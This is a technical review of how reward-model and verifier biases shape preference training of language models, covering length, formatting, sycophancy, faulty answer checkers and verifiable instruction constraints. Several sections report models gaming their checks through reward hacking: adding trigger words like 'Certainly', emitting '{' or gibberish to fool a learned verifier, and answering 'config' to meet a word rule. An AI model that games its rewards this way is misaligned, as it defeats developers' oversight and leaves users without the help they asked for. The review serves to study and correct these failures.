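Lamparth and colleagues found a more harmful side effect using GRPO instead of DPO. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed these problems. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed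 at their original levels.

A length penalty also penalises expressions of doubt, because caveats add words. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend checking length, confidence and agreement with the user in the optimised model's answers, because testing the scorer on a fixed dataset cannot reveal how optimisation changes these traits.

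### Lists, bold text and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers favour formatting for its own sake. They removed one kind of formatting from each answer and had several scorers compare the two versions. With ties counted as half a win, the formatted version won 90% of GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons for bold text, 87% for links, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. An unbiased scorer would produce figures close to 50%.

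People seem to partly share this preference for formatting. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones contained bold text. When GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These comparisons isolate the effect of formatting less well than the edited copies do, because better models may also format their answers more.

A reward model can learn such a preference from very few biased examples. The researchers took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, removed every example that contained the format in question, and then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

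| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text (%) | Prefers lists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The smallest addition was at most 100 pairs, but the rest of the data contained no examples of the format, so nothing counteracted the biased pairs. The experiment shows that a reward model with no existing preference can learn one from very little data. It does not show that 1% of the data can outweigh the other 99% when the two conflict.

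When a reward model is biased towards a format, that format becomes more common among the answers it selects. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model biased towards bold text and lists to pick the best of 256 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

Training had a larger effect. An SFT model whose answers had less formatting generated five answers per prompt, the biased reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. The offline version sampled all its answers from the SFT model, using about 60,000 prompts. The iterative version split the same prompts into three rounds and sampled from the latest model in each, so both versions used the same number of reward model scores.

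| Model | Bold text (%) | Lists (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 |

After its first round, the iterative model was about as biased as the offline model, although it had seen only a third of the prompts. The model already used more bold text, so its new samples gave the scorer more bold text to reward. Fresh sampling improved results in the semi-online DPO experiments, but it therefore also makes a scorer's bias more harmful. Win rates rose along with the formatting, but they may overstate the improvement because the judge, GPT-4, favours formatted answers.

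Labels that favour a format do not always have such a large effect. In MultiPref, people favoured answers with Markdown about as strongly as they favoured long ones. DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer, but raised the share with Markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty across runs. Ferrara and colleagues used existing pairs without resampling, which may explain part of the difference from iterative DPO.

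Deleting every pair that contains a list or bold text is a poor remedy. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data this way, and the reward model's average accuracy on a standard test fell from 84.5% to 78.4%. Training a reward model with two outputs that add up to the score worked better. An extra loss term trains one output to track the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, so the second can serve as a measure of quality. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation unstable, but grouping the formatted pairs together solved this. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and that for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while average accuracy was 85.7%.

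### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, can interact with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a rule that favours short answers could also favour agreement. However, the length penalty in their experiment did not measurably increase sycophancy.

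Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a model more agreeable. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and divide the SFT model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For the exact solution of the penalised objective, agreement rises if and only if

average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

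Suppose the SFT model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores one point higher than every answer that corrects the user. The optimal model agrees 40% of the time at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5.

When β is large, optimisation is weak and the condition reduces to comparing average scores. Under stronger optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result. For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, 0.3. At β = 10, agreement falls very slightly from 20%, but it rises to 31% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 0.5. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect training to reduce sycophancy.

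Best-of-N follows a similar rule but weights each answer by u^(N−1) instead of exp(r/β), where u is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. With N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.53 and one at the 90th has a weight of 0.001, so how often the selected answer agrees with the user depends almost entirely on how often the highest-scoring answers do.

The bias in the scores can come from the labels. Shapira and colleagues measure it using mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. Their statistic is the average, over such pairs, of

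log[ P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred) ]

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections exactly when the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, averaged across pairs, is positive. Agreeing answers can win most pairs and still have the lower average score. For example, if people prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.09. Preference data often contain only one vote per pair, which is too few to estimate each pair's probability directly, so developers would need repeated votes or a fitted model to estimate the average log-odds.

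Shapira and colleagues then examined public reward models. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They did not test DPO, but the condition should carry over because DPO aims at the same optimal model.

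The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β · log[ average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers ]

or zero if this is negative. In the example with a few very high scores, λ is 0.57 at β = 1 and returns agreement to 20%. Of all the models that agree no more often than the SFT model, the corrected one stays closest to the model that unpenalised training would produce. It keeps whatever sycophancy the SFT model already had. Someone also has to detect both the false belief and the endorsement, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways that it misses. The researchers did not test the correction in training. In a hybrid pipeline, a developer would presumably have to subtract the penalty before choosing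 the pairs, since DPO never sees the scores.

### Editing the scorer

A scorer may have several of these biases at once. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces them without retraining the reward model. In most reward models, the last layer multiplies the hidden state h by a list of weights w to produce the score, and the method changes only w.

The method covers seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each one, it learns to detect the attribute from h and finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then removes part of the weight in that direction:

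new w = w − λ · (w·C)/(C·C) · C

Here λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1 the score no longer rises or falls with the detected attribute, at least on the data used to find C. The method picks the value of λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by at most two percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes without preference labels, by how strongly they affect the scores, and combines up to four edits.

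Liu and colleagues used a reward model, in its original and edited versions, to choose the best of 16, 64 or 256 answers from two small models. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the selection, rated the quality of the chosen answers and marked the needlessly wordy ones. Each cell gives the result with the original reward model, then with the edited one.

| Model | Candidates | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy (%) | Words |
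|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 / 4.97 | 65 / 55 | 246 / 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 / 4.85 | 64 / 55 | 253 / 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 / 4.97 | 65 / 59 | 265 / 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 / 4.39 | 70 / 57 | 263 / 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 / 4.58 | 72 / 57 | 263 / 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 / 4.49 | 74 / 62 | 267 / 225 |

Editing the scorer shortened the chosen answers by 10–17% with no loss of quality. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 had much less effect on length, adding only 19 words to the original scorer's choices for one model and four for the other.

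The researchers also trained both models with GRPO instead of DPO. Training with the original reward model raised the share of wordy answers from 53% to 74% for Qwen3-4B, while training with the edited one raised it only to 58%. Both models also gave fewer sycophantic answers when trained with the edited reward model, but on 100 test prompts the differences were only four answers for one model and eight for the other.

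One of the paper's most striking results is weaker evidence because it comes from a set of 1,000 human comparisons in which people always preferred the shorter answer. The edit raised this reward model's accuracy on that set from 20% to 56%, but a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would have scored 100%.

### When users do want longer answers

Users often have good reasons to prefer a long or structured answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an analysis that found longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. A numbered list of steps is also easier to follow than the same steps in a paragraph, so some of the preference for lists that Zhang and colleagues measured may be reasonable, even though the words in both versions were the same.

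A correction that ignores a real correlation between quality and the feature it targets can make the scorer worse. In the worked model, quality q and the irrelevant feature f were independent. If h contained just those two numbers, BiasReducer's edit at full strength would turn the score q + 0.5f into q, which is ideal. But suppose f is length and has a correlation of 0.3 with q, so longer answers are better on average. The same edit then gives about 0.78q − 0.23f. This score is uncorrelated with length only because it penalises the longer of two equally good answers. The limit on lost accuracy only partly guards against such errors.

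This kind of overcorrection already occurs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older model favoured long answers, while some of the newest ones penalised them. The paper's standard allows a reward model to consider length, as long as length alone never makes it prefer a wrong answer to a right one. This separates bias from preference where someone can check correctness, but it offers little help with a letter or a piece of advice.

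Ferrara and colleagues proved that votes from people who truly value length can be identical to votes from people who all share a bias towards it. In BA-DPO, adding a constant to the reward of every long answer and subtracting it from θ leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The votes therefore show how annotators differ from one another, but not how much of their common preference should count.

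Some preferences are easy to identify as bias. In another experiment, Ferrara and colleagues ended each answer with a first name, which has no bearing on the answer's quality, and simulated annotators who mostly favoured women's names. DPO raised the smaller model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at 55%. For length and formatting, where bias is harder to identify, they suggest collecting a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased and using it to set the overall level of the correction.

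## What happens when the checker is wrong?

A program that compares final answers ignores length, bold text and flattery, which is a good reason to use one where the task allows it. But it sometimes rejects a right answer (a false negative) or accepts a wrong one (a false positive). A false negative can become the rejected answer in a preference pair, and a false positive can become the chosen one.

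### How often do checkers err?

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgement as the standard. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was about 99% or higher. Recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, ranged from 78% to 95% depending on the checker and the problem set. On general science questions, recall was 35% to 58%. One rejected answer was 45°, where the answer key had π/4.

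In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the 226,000 that had the required format but failed a rule-based check. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual review of 200 found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and then notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. Since there were about a million answers in total, the checker probably rejected around one in ten of the right answers, which agrees with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured.

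A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four common checkers on reference answers that had been rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning. On identical inputs, the checkers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin varied the form on purpose, so these figures exaggerate how often the checkers fail on ordinary answers. Xin also found a false positive in one checker, which allowed an error proportional to the size of the reference answer. It therefore rejected 101 when the reference was 100 but accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000.

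Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs, because a short list of tests cannot cover every input. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one study, the original tests for a set of short Python problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer list rejected, although only about half of these proved wrong on inspection. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what the checker tests and who built it. When tests written by a language model err, for example, they mostly do so by rejecting correct programs.

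### Why false negatives cost more in pairs

When developers fine-tune only on accepted answers, a wrongly rejected answer is merely lost. DPO can use the same answer as the rejected half of a pair and lower its probability. How often this happens depends on the model as well as the checker. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right and c the checker's recall, and assume there are no false positives. The checker rejects a share p(1 − c) of all answers although they are right, along with the 1 − p that are wrong. The share of "wrong" answers that are actually right is therefore

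p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + 1 − p]

| Checker's recall | p = 50% | p = 75% | p = 90% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 8% | 16% |
| 90% | 9% | 23% | 47% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 82% | 90% |

As the model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the checker still rejects the same share of its correct answers. A checker with 90% recall does little damage to a weak model's data, but most of the answers it rejects from a strong model are correct. Recall can also fall as the model improves. Huang and colleagues found lower recall for two reasoning models than for weaker models, because the problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers that are harder to match. A developer who resamples for several rounds with the same checker should expect more of the rejected answers to be correct each time.

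If the checker rejects some right answers but never accepts wrong ones, both answers in a faulty pair are right. DPO then trains the model to favour whatever separates the two, which is often just the form that the checker recognises. This does not directly push the model towards wrong answers, but such pairs are ties, and training on tied pairs made models refuse fewer unsafe requests in experiments by Razin and colleagues.

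The formula covers all rejected answers, but not all of them enter pairs. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain some of it. If a checker rejects every right answer to a problem, no pair forms and the only loss is that the model doesn't train on that problem. Faulty pairs form when the model writes the same answer in several forms and the checker accepts only some of them, so a single rejected answer among 16 is suspect.

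### When right answers are lucky

False positives are most common on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem properly with probability α and, when it fails, passes the check anyway with probability ε. The share of accepted answers that are false positives is

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then about 5% for a problem the model solves half the time, and 49% for one it solves 5% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change these shares, but it brings more of the hard problems into the training data. The harder problem here has at least one accepted answer 19% of the time with two samples and 81% of the time with 16.

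In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to eight answers per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then reviewed 100 accepted answers from each group. They judged 28% to be false positives when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With samples of this size, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is clear.

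These rates are far above the 1% or so that Huang and colleagues found, mainly because the standard is stricter. Rao and colleagues told language model judges to fail a correct answer if its reasoning was unsound, and the human reviewers presumably did the same. Many of these "false positives" are therefore correct final answers that the model reached by luck.

An alternative, PACE, samples only two answers per problem. If one is right and one is wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are right, PACE drops the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of its failed attempts and the known answer, and the model writes a corrected solution. To catch solutions that simply end with the supplied answer, PACE removes the final answer and has the model derive it again from the remaining steps. If the correction passes, it becomes the chosen answer and a failed attempt becomes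 the rejected one.

Rao and colleagues compared PACE with DPO-R1, which pairs correct samples with incorrect ones, over four rounds of DPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with the relative processing time per problem in brackets.

| Model | Before | DPO-R1, 2 samples | DPO-R1, 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 (0.8) | 20.7 (4.0) | 22.2 (0.8) |
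| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 (0.9) | 57.8 (5.2) | 57.5 (1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 (1.4) | 56.9 (7.2) | 57.6 (1.7) |

PACE matched or beat 16 samples in about a fifth of the time. But most of the time saved comes from drawing fewer samples, since DPO-R1 with two samples was only 0.5 to 0.9 points behind PACE. The evidence that 16 samples do harm comes from the Llama model, and the harm disappeared when every version trained on 5,000 pairs. Accuracy was then 21.3% or 21.4% at every sample size, and 21.9% with PACE. The Llama model's starting score on Math500 was also 29.0% here but 47.4% in the tests by Lanchantin and colleagues, so some of its improvement may be specific to this set-up.

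Rao and colleagues also tested DPO with a faulty answer key, replacing 20% of the reference answers with "0". For those problems, a correct solution usually fails and a wrong one ending in 0 passes, so a pair's labels can be reversed. Samples matched a false key 28.1% of the time with 16 samples, 4.3% with two and 4.9% with PACE. After four rounds, accuracy was 19.1%, 12.7% and 20.4% respectively. The two-sample version did worst, although it had the lowest rate of false matches. Rao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of pairs, but the faulty key removed only 12% of them, and the same method had reached 21.7% with a clean key. The collapse remains unexplained, and a low rate of false positives evidently does not guarantee stable training.

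### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Some checker errors depend on a feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors systematic and compares them with random ones in online reinforcement learning. The models added and subtracted decimal numbers, a task where a program can always determine the correct answer, and the researchers deliberately built specific faults into the checker. The table shows how often the trained models solved a test problem in one attempt.

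| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Olmo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
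| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models found a form of answer that the checker accepted. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. When the word "Certainly" triggered false acceptance, the model added the word and went on reasoning more or less correctly. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

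Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the trigger is before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. They tested this with three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, which were worse than average. After training that rewarded the phrase, the model repeated its instructions and had a true success rate of 2%. "Let me verify" was also linked to worse answers but was less than half as common, and rewarding it had almost no effect. A checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how training turned out. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer produces fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

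The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey show a similar pattern, but models vary in how well they tolerate random errors. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% were reversed.

### How much of this applies to DPO?

All of these trigger experiments used online reinforcement learning, so we can only infer how they apply to DPO. DPO should also pull a model towards a trigger. Suppose 10% of sampled answers contain a word that guarantees acceptance, and half of the others are right. The word then appears in 18% of the accepted answers and in none of the rejected ones. DPO learns from such differences, and a small β amplifies the effect.

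The runaway growth should be weaker in a single round with a fixed batch, because the model cannot learn a trigger that its samples do not contain, and using the trigger more often does not create new pairs that reward it. Iterative DPO with the same checker restores the feedback loop, as it did with bold text.

The reassuring result about false negatives may not hold as well for a fixed batch of preference pairs. In online training, a model that learns to avoid a format the checker wrongly rejects stops triggering those errors, but in a fixed batch the faulty pairs stay in the data for every pass. Random errors should still partly cancel out across many prompts, though PACE's faulty-key experiment shows that an iterative DPO run can fail badly when 20% of the answer key is wrong.

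### Do better checkers help?

A common remedy is to check answers with rules first and use a language model to recheck only the ones the rules reject. Huang and colleagues tried this in online training, with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker. The trained model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer.

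Xu and colleagues trained a model of the same size, TinyV, to detect false negatives. It added only 6% overhead to online training and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.6 points. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark they had built from questions whose answers are hard to check, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three, it rose by an average of 0.2 points. However, a rule-based checker scored those three, so it would have given no credit for right answers in forms it could not match. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain on the same three was 1.6 points.

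A model can also learn to exploit a second checker. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small checker on examples of correct checking, which raised its precision and recall on answers that the rules had rejected. After about 450 steps of online training against it, the model being trained learned to produce a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which often passed. The checker's scores rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The checker without fine-tuning showed no such failure in training, but it accepted meaningless symbols in 23.6% of direct tests, so a stronger model might have learned to exploit it too.

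Both of these checkers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which gives misleading text more chances to influence them. xVerify, a three-billion-parameter checker that gives only a verdict, accepted at most about 1% of trick answers of each main type. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This result favours verdict-only checkers, but it comes from a single run.

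Using an accurate checker occasionally also helps. In the arithmetic experiments, using one at every tenth step largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one at every second step. In most cases, the model still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

A fixed batch makes resource-intensive checking more practical, since each answer needs a score only once. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) combined GPT-5.4-Mini with code rules derived from recurring errors. The combination judged 93.1% of answers correctly on average across four test sets, against 91.0% for the same model with standard instructions and 65.8% for a popular rule-based checker. They did not use it to train a model. They reviewed 80 of the remaining disagreements and found that 53 involved ambiguity or doubtful labels. For instance, whether 1 + 3.14 is acceptable for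 1 + π depends on the question.

DPO also lets developers leave out doubtful answers. They could choose only answers that pass the rules and reject only answers that fail both the rules and a second checker. In Huang and colleagues' tests on one training set, the best second checker recovered 80% of the right answers that the rules had missed. If it did as well here, with p at 95% and the rules' recall at 90%, the share of right answers among the rejected ones would fall from 66% to about 28%. The researchers did not test this arrangement. It would also limit gaming, because a wrong answer that passed only the second checker would be left out of the training data rather than chosen.

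## How can an answer pass every rule and still miss what the user wanted?

A rule can work as written and still cover only part of a request. In the sky example, the user asked for an explanation in two sentences. A program that allows at most two sentences correctly accepts C, F, G and H and correctly rejects A, B, D and E. Pairing each accepted answer with each rejected one gives 16 preference pairs. C, the only answer that did what the user asked, is the chosen answer in four of them. In the other 12, a vague, wrong or broken answer is preferred to a longer one.

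The shorter answer is preferred in every pair here, whereas the longer one was preferred in all ten pairs that passed the RS-DPO threshold. Each of the four accepted answers is preferred to A, B, D and E, but no pair compares two accepted answers, so nothing in these pairs favours C over a 12-word fragment.

### Turning constraints into preference pairs

Programs can check a word limit, a required keyword or an output format with very little compute, so such constraints are attractive for building training data. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) automates the process with a method called AutoIF, which starts from a short list of hand-written constraints. A language model writes variations on them, along with several checking programs and test cases for each. AutoIF keeps a program only if it runs and gives the right result on more than half of the test cases.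 The language model then translates each program back into an instruction, and AutoIF drops the constraint if the translation contradicts the original.

AutoIF next attaches the constraints to real user requests and samples answers. An answer that passes more than half of the checking programs can become the chosen answer in a DPO pair, and one that fails all of them can become the rejected one. Some combinations of request and constraint make no sense, such as a news article limited to two words. A language model therefore rates how well the request, constraint and answer fit together on a scale of 1 to 10, and AutoIF discards anything below 8. Without this filter, scores fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

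When GPT-4 wrote the training data, fine-tuning on accepted answers raised Qwen2-7B's score from 43.6% to 52.9% on IFEval, a test with 25 kinds of constraint that programs can check. DPO then raised it to 59.3%. But on FollowBench, where GPT-4 judges constraints that simple code cannot check, DPO lowered the score from 55.1% to 54.4%. When a weaker model wrote the data, DPO on fixed pairs added less than a point on either test, while DPO with fresh samples added two to three.

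DPO helped less in later attempts. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on pairs of passing and failing answers. Only a fifth of the prompts produced a usable pair. The IFEval score fell from 72.6% to 71.5%, whereas their online reinforcement learning method reached 83.7%.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, the online method, on the same prompts and checks. An SFT model that scored 72.8% on IFEval reached 76.9% with DPO and 85.8% with GRPO. The DPO pairs came from five other models, while GRPO used answers the model generated during training, so the source of the answers may explain part of the difference. Neither study reports how well its DPO models answered the requests, apart from meeting the constraints.

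### Do models learn the constraint or the test?

A model can also learn to satisfy the constraints it has practised without becoming better at following instructions in general. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test this, using 300 prompts with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench, although many far smaller models already scored above 80% on IFEval. Tülu 3's eight-billion-parameter DPO model scored 81.1% on IFEval and 25.5% on IFBench.

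The researchers conclude that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. The gap between the two tests overstates the problem, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench. One of their training experiments gives cleaner evidence. They used GRPO to train a model on the same kinds of constraint as the test but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test's own range, so part of the skill was tied to particular numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

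Models trained on up to five or six constraints per prompt also did better than those trained on fewer, although no IFBench prompt has more than two. Varying a word limit and combining it with other constraints would probably also help when selecting DPO pairs, but these experiments used online training.

### Better compliance, worse answers

After GRPO training on varied constraints, the Tülu model's IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the prompt posed a problem about a flower shop's profits and also required certain keywords, highlighted text and at least 972 words. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over and never did the calculation.

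Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured both constraint satisfaction and answer quality in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Programs checked whether answers met the IFBench constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each answer dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers trained five models with GRPO (counting two small Qwen3 models, each with and without written-out reasoning, as four) and rewarded only the share of constraints satisfied. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

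One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound explanation that met the limit, but after training it answered only "config", which also met the limit.

After training, quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model went from failing the check to passing it. Some loss is acceptable when a constraint is awkward, and a judge that ignores the constraint will mark an answer down for obeying it. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already passed before training, and new compliance cannot explain that drop. When the smallest model trained without written-out reasoning, its answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to break a rule about words.

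Much larger models have the same weakness. A panel of three judge models gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request a score of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This passed the check for five numbers, but the panel gave it 2.00.

Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of released Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with one checkpoint from after DPO and one from after the RLVR stage that followed. In every pair, the RLVR checkpoint satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well. The RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so the constraint checks may not be the only cause.

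DPO did better in that comparison, but Olmo 3's DPO pairs did not come mainly from constraint checks, so the result is little evidence of how DPO behaves on pairs like the 16 in the sky example. Such pairs should also push a model towards whatever makes the checks easy to pass. As with faulty checkers, the effect should be weaker in a single round with a fixed batch than when the model samples again after each round.

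### Checking the rest of the request

The most direct remedy is to score the parts of the request that the program ignores. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, split the work between two checkers. Code checked length, format and keywords, a reasoning model judged style and content, and the reward was the average of the two. They trained Tülu 3's SFT model with GRPO under different versions of this reward:

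| Reward | IFEval (%) | CFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code checks only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Code checks and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |

Training on code checks alone made the model worse on CFBench, which covers a broader range of constraints. About 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so code checks alone left most of each request unscored. Training with both code checks and a judge raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.9% to 22.0%. That looks better than the fall Pyatkin and colleagues saw, but the starting model was much weaker, and the finished Tülu 3 model, whose training included DPO, scored 39.9% in the same evaluation.

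IFDecorator adds an intent check, in which a language model extracts what the user was trying to achieve and judges whether the answer achieves it. The answer earns a reward only if it passes this check and all the others. To measure cheating separately, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts with tempting shortcuts. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and a model falls into the trap if it puts the word "title" in the brackets instead of an actual title.

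With the intent check, the model was caught taking shortcuts on 7.6% of trap prompts, down from 14.5%. When scripts were the only reward, that share peaked at 65.7% during training. A run without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, higher than any of the paper's models with the check, so a developer relying on IFEval alone would have picked the worse model. The traps detect only four known kinds of shortcut and would miss a fifth.

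A general reward model can do a similar job. Pyatkin and colleagues started with each answer's constraint reward. If it was above zero, they added 1 when the reward model's score exceeded a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. An answer that failed the checks got no bonus, however high the reward model scored it.

This scheme would work well on the sky example. With a threshold of 1 on the original scores, C gets 2 points, F, G and H get 0.5 each, and the four long answers get 0. If we keep only pairs with a gap of at least 1 point, seven remain, and C is the chosen answer in all of them. The reward model ranked C third, but it was good enough because it was only used to compare C with the other short answers.

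### Rewarding likely answers, within limits

Judges and reward models add computation and bring their own biases. Yoon and colleagues looked for a signal of quality in a model that developers already have, the frozen reference model. Their method, CALIF, measures how probable an answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint:

ℓ(y) = average over the tokens of y of log π_ref(token | request alone, earlier tokens)

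An answer that abandons the request tends to score low. One prompt asked about relativistic speed and required an emoji after every sentence. The original model's answer scored −1.25, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 29%. After training on checks alone, the model wrote one sentence about the topic and one that restated the emoji rule. That answer scored −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

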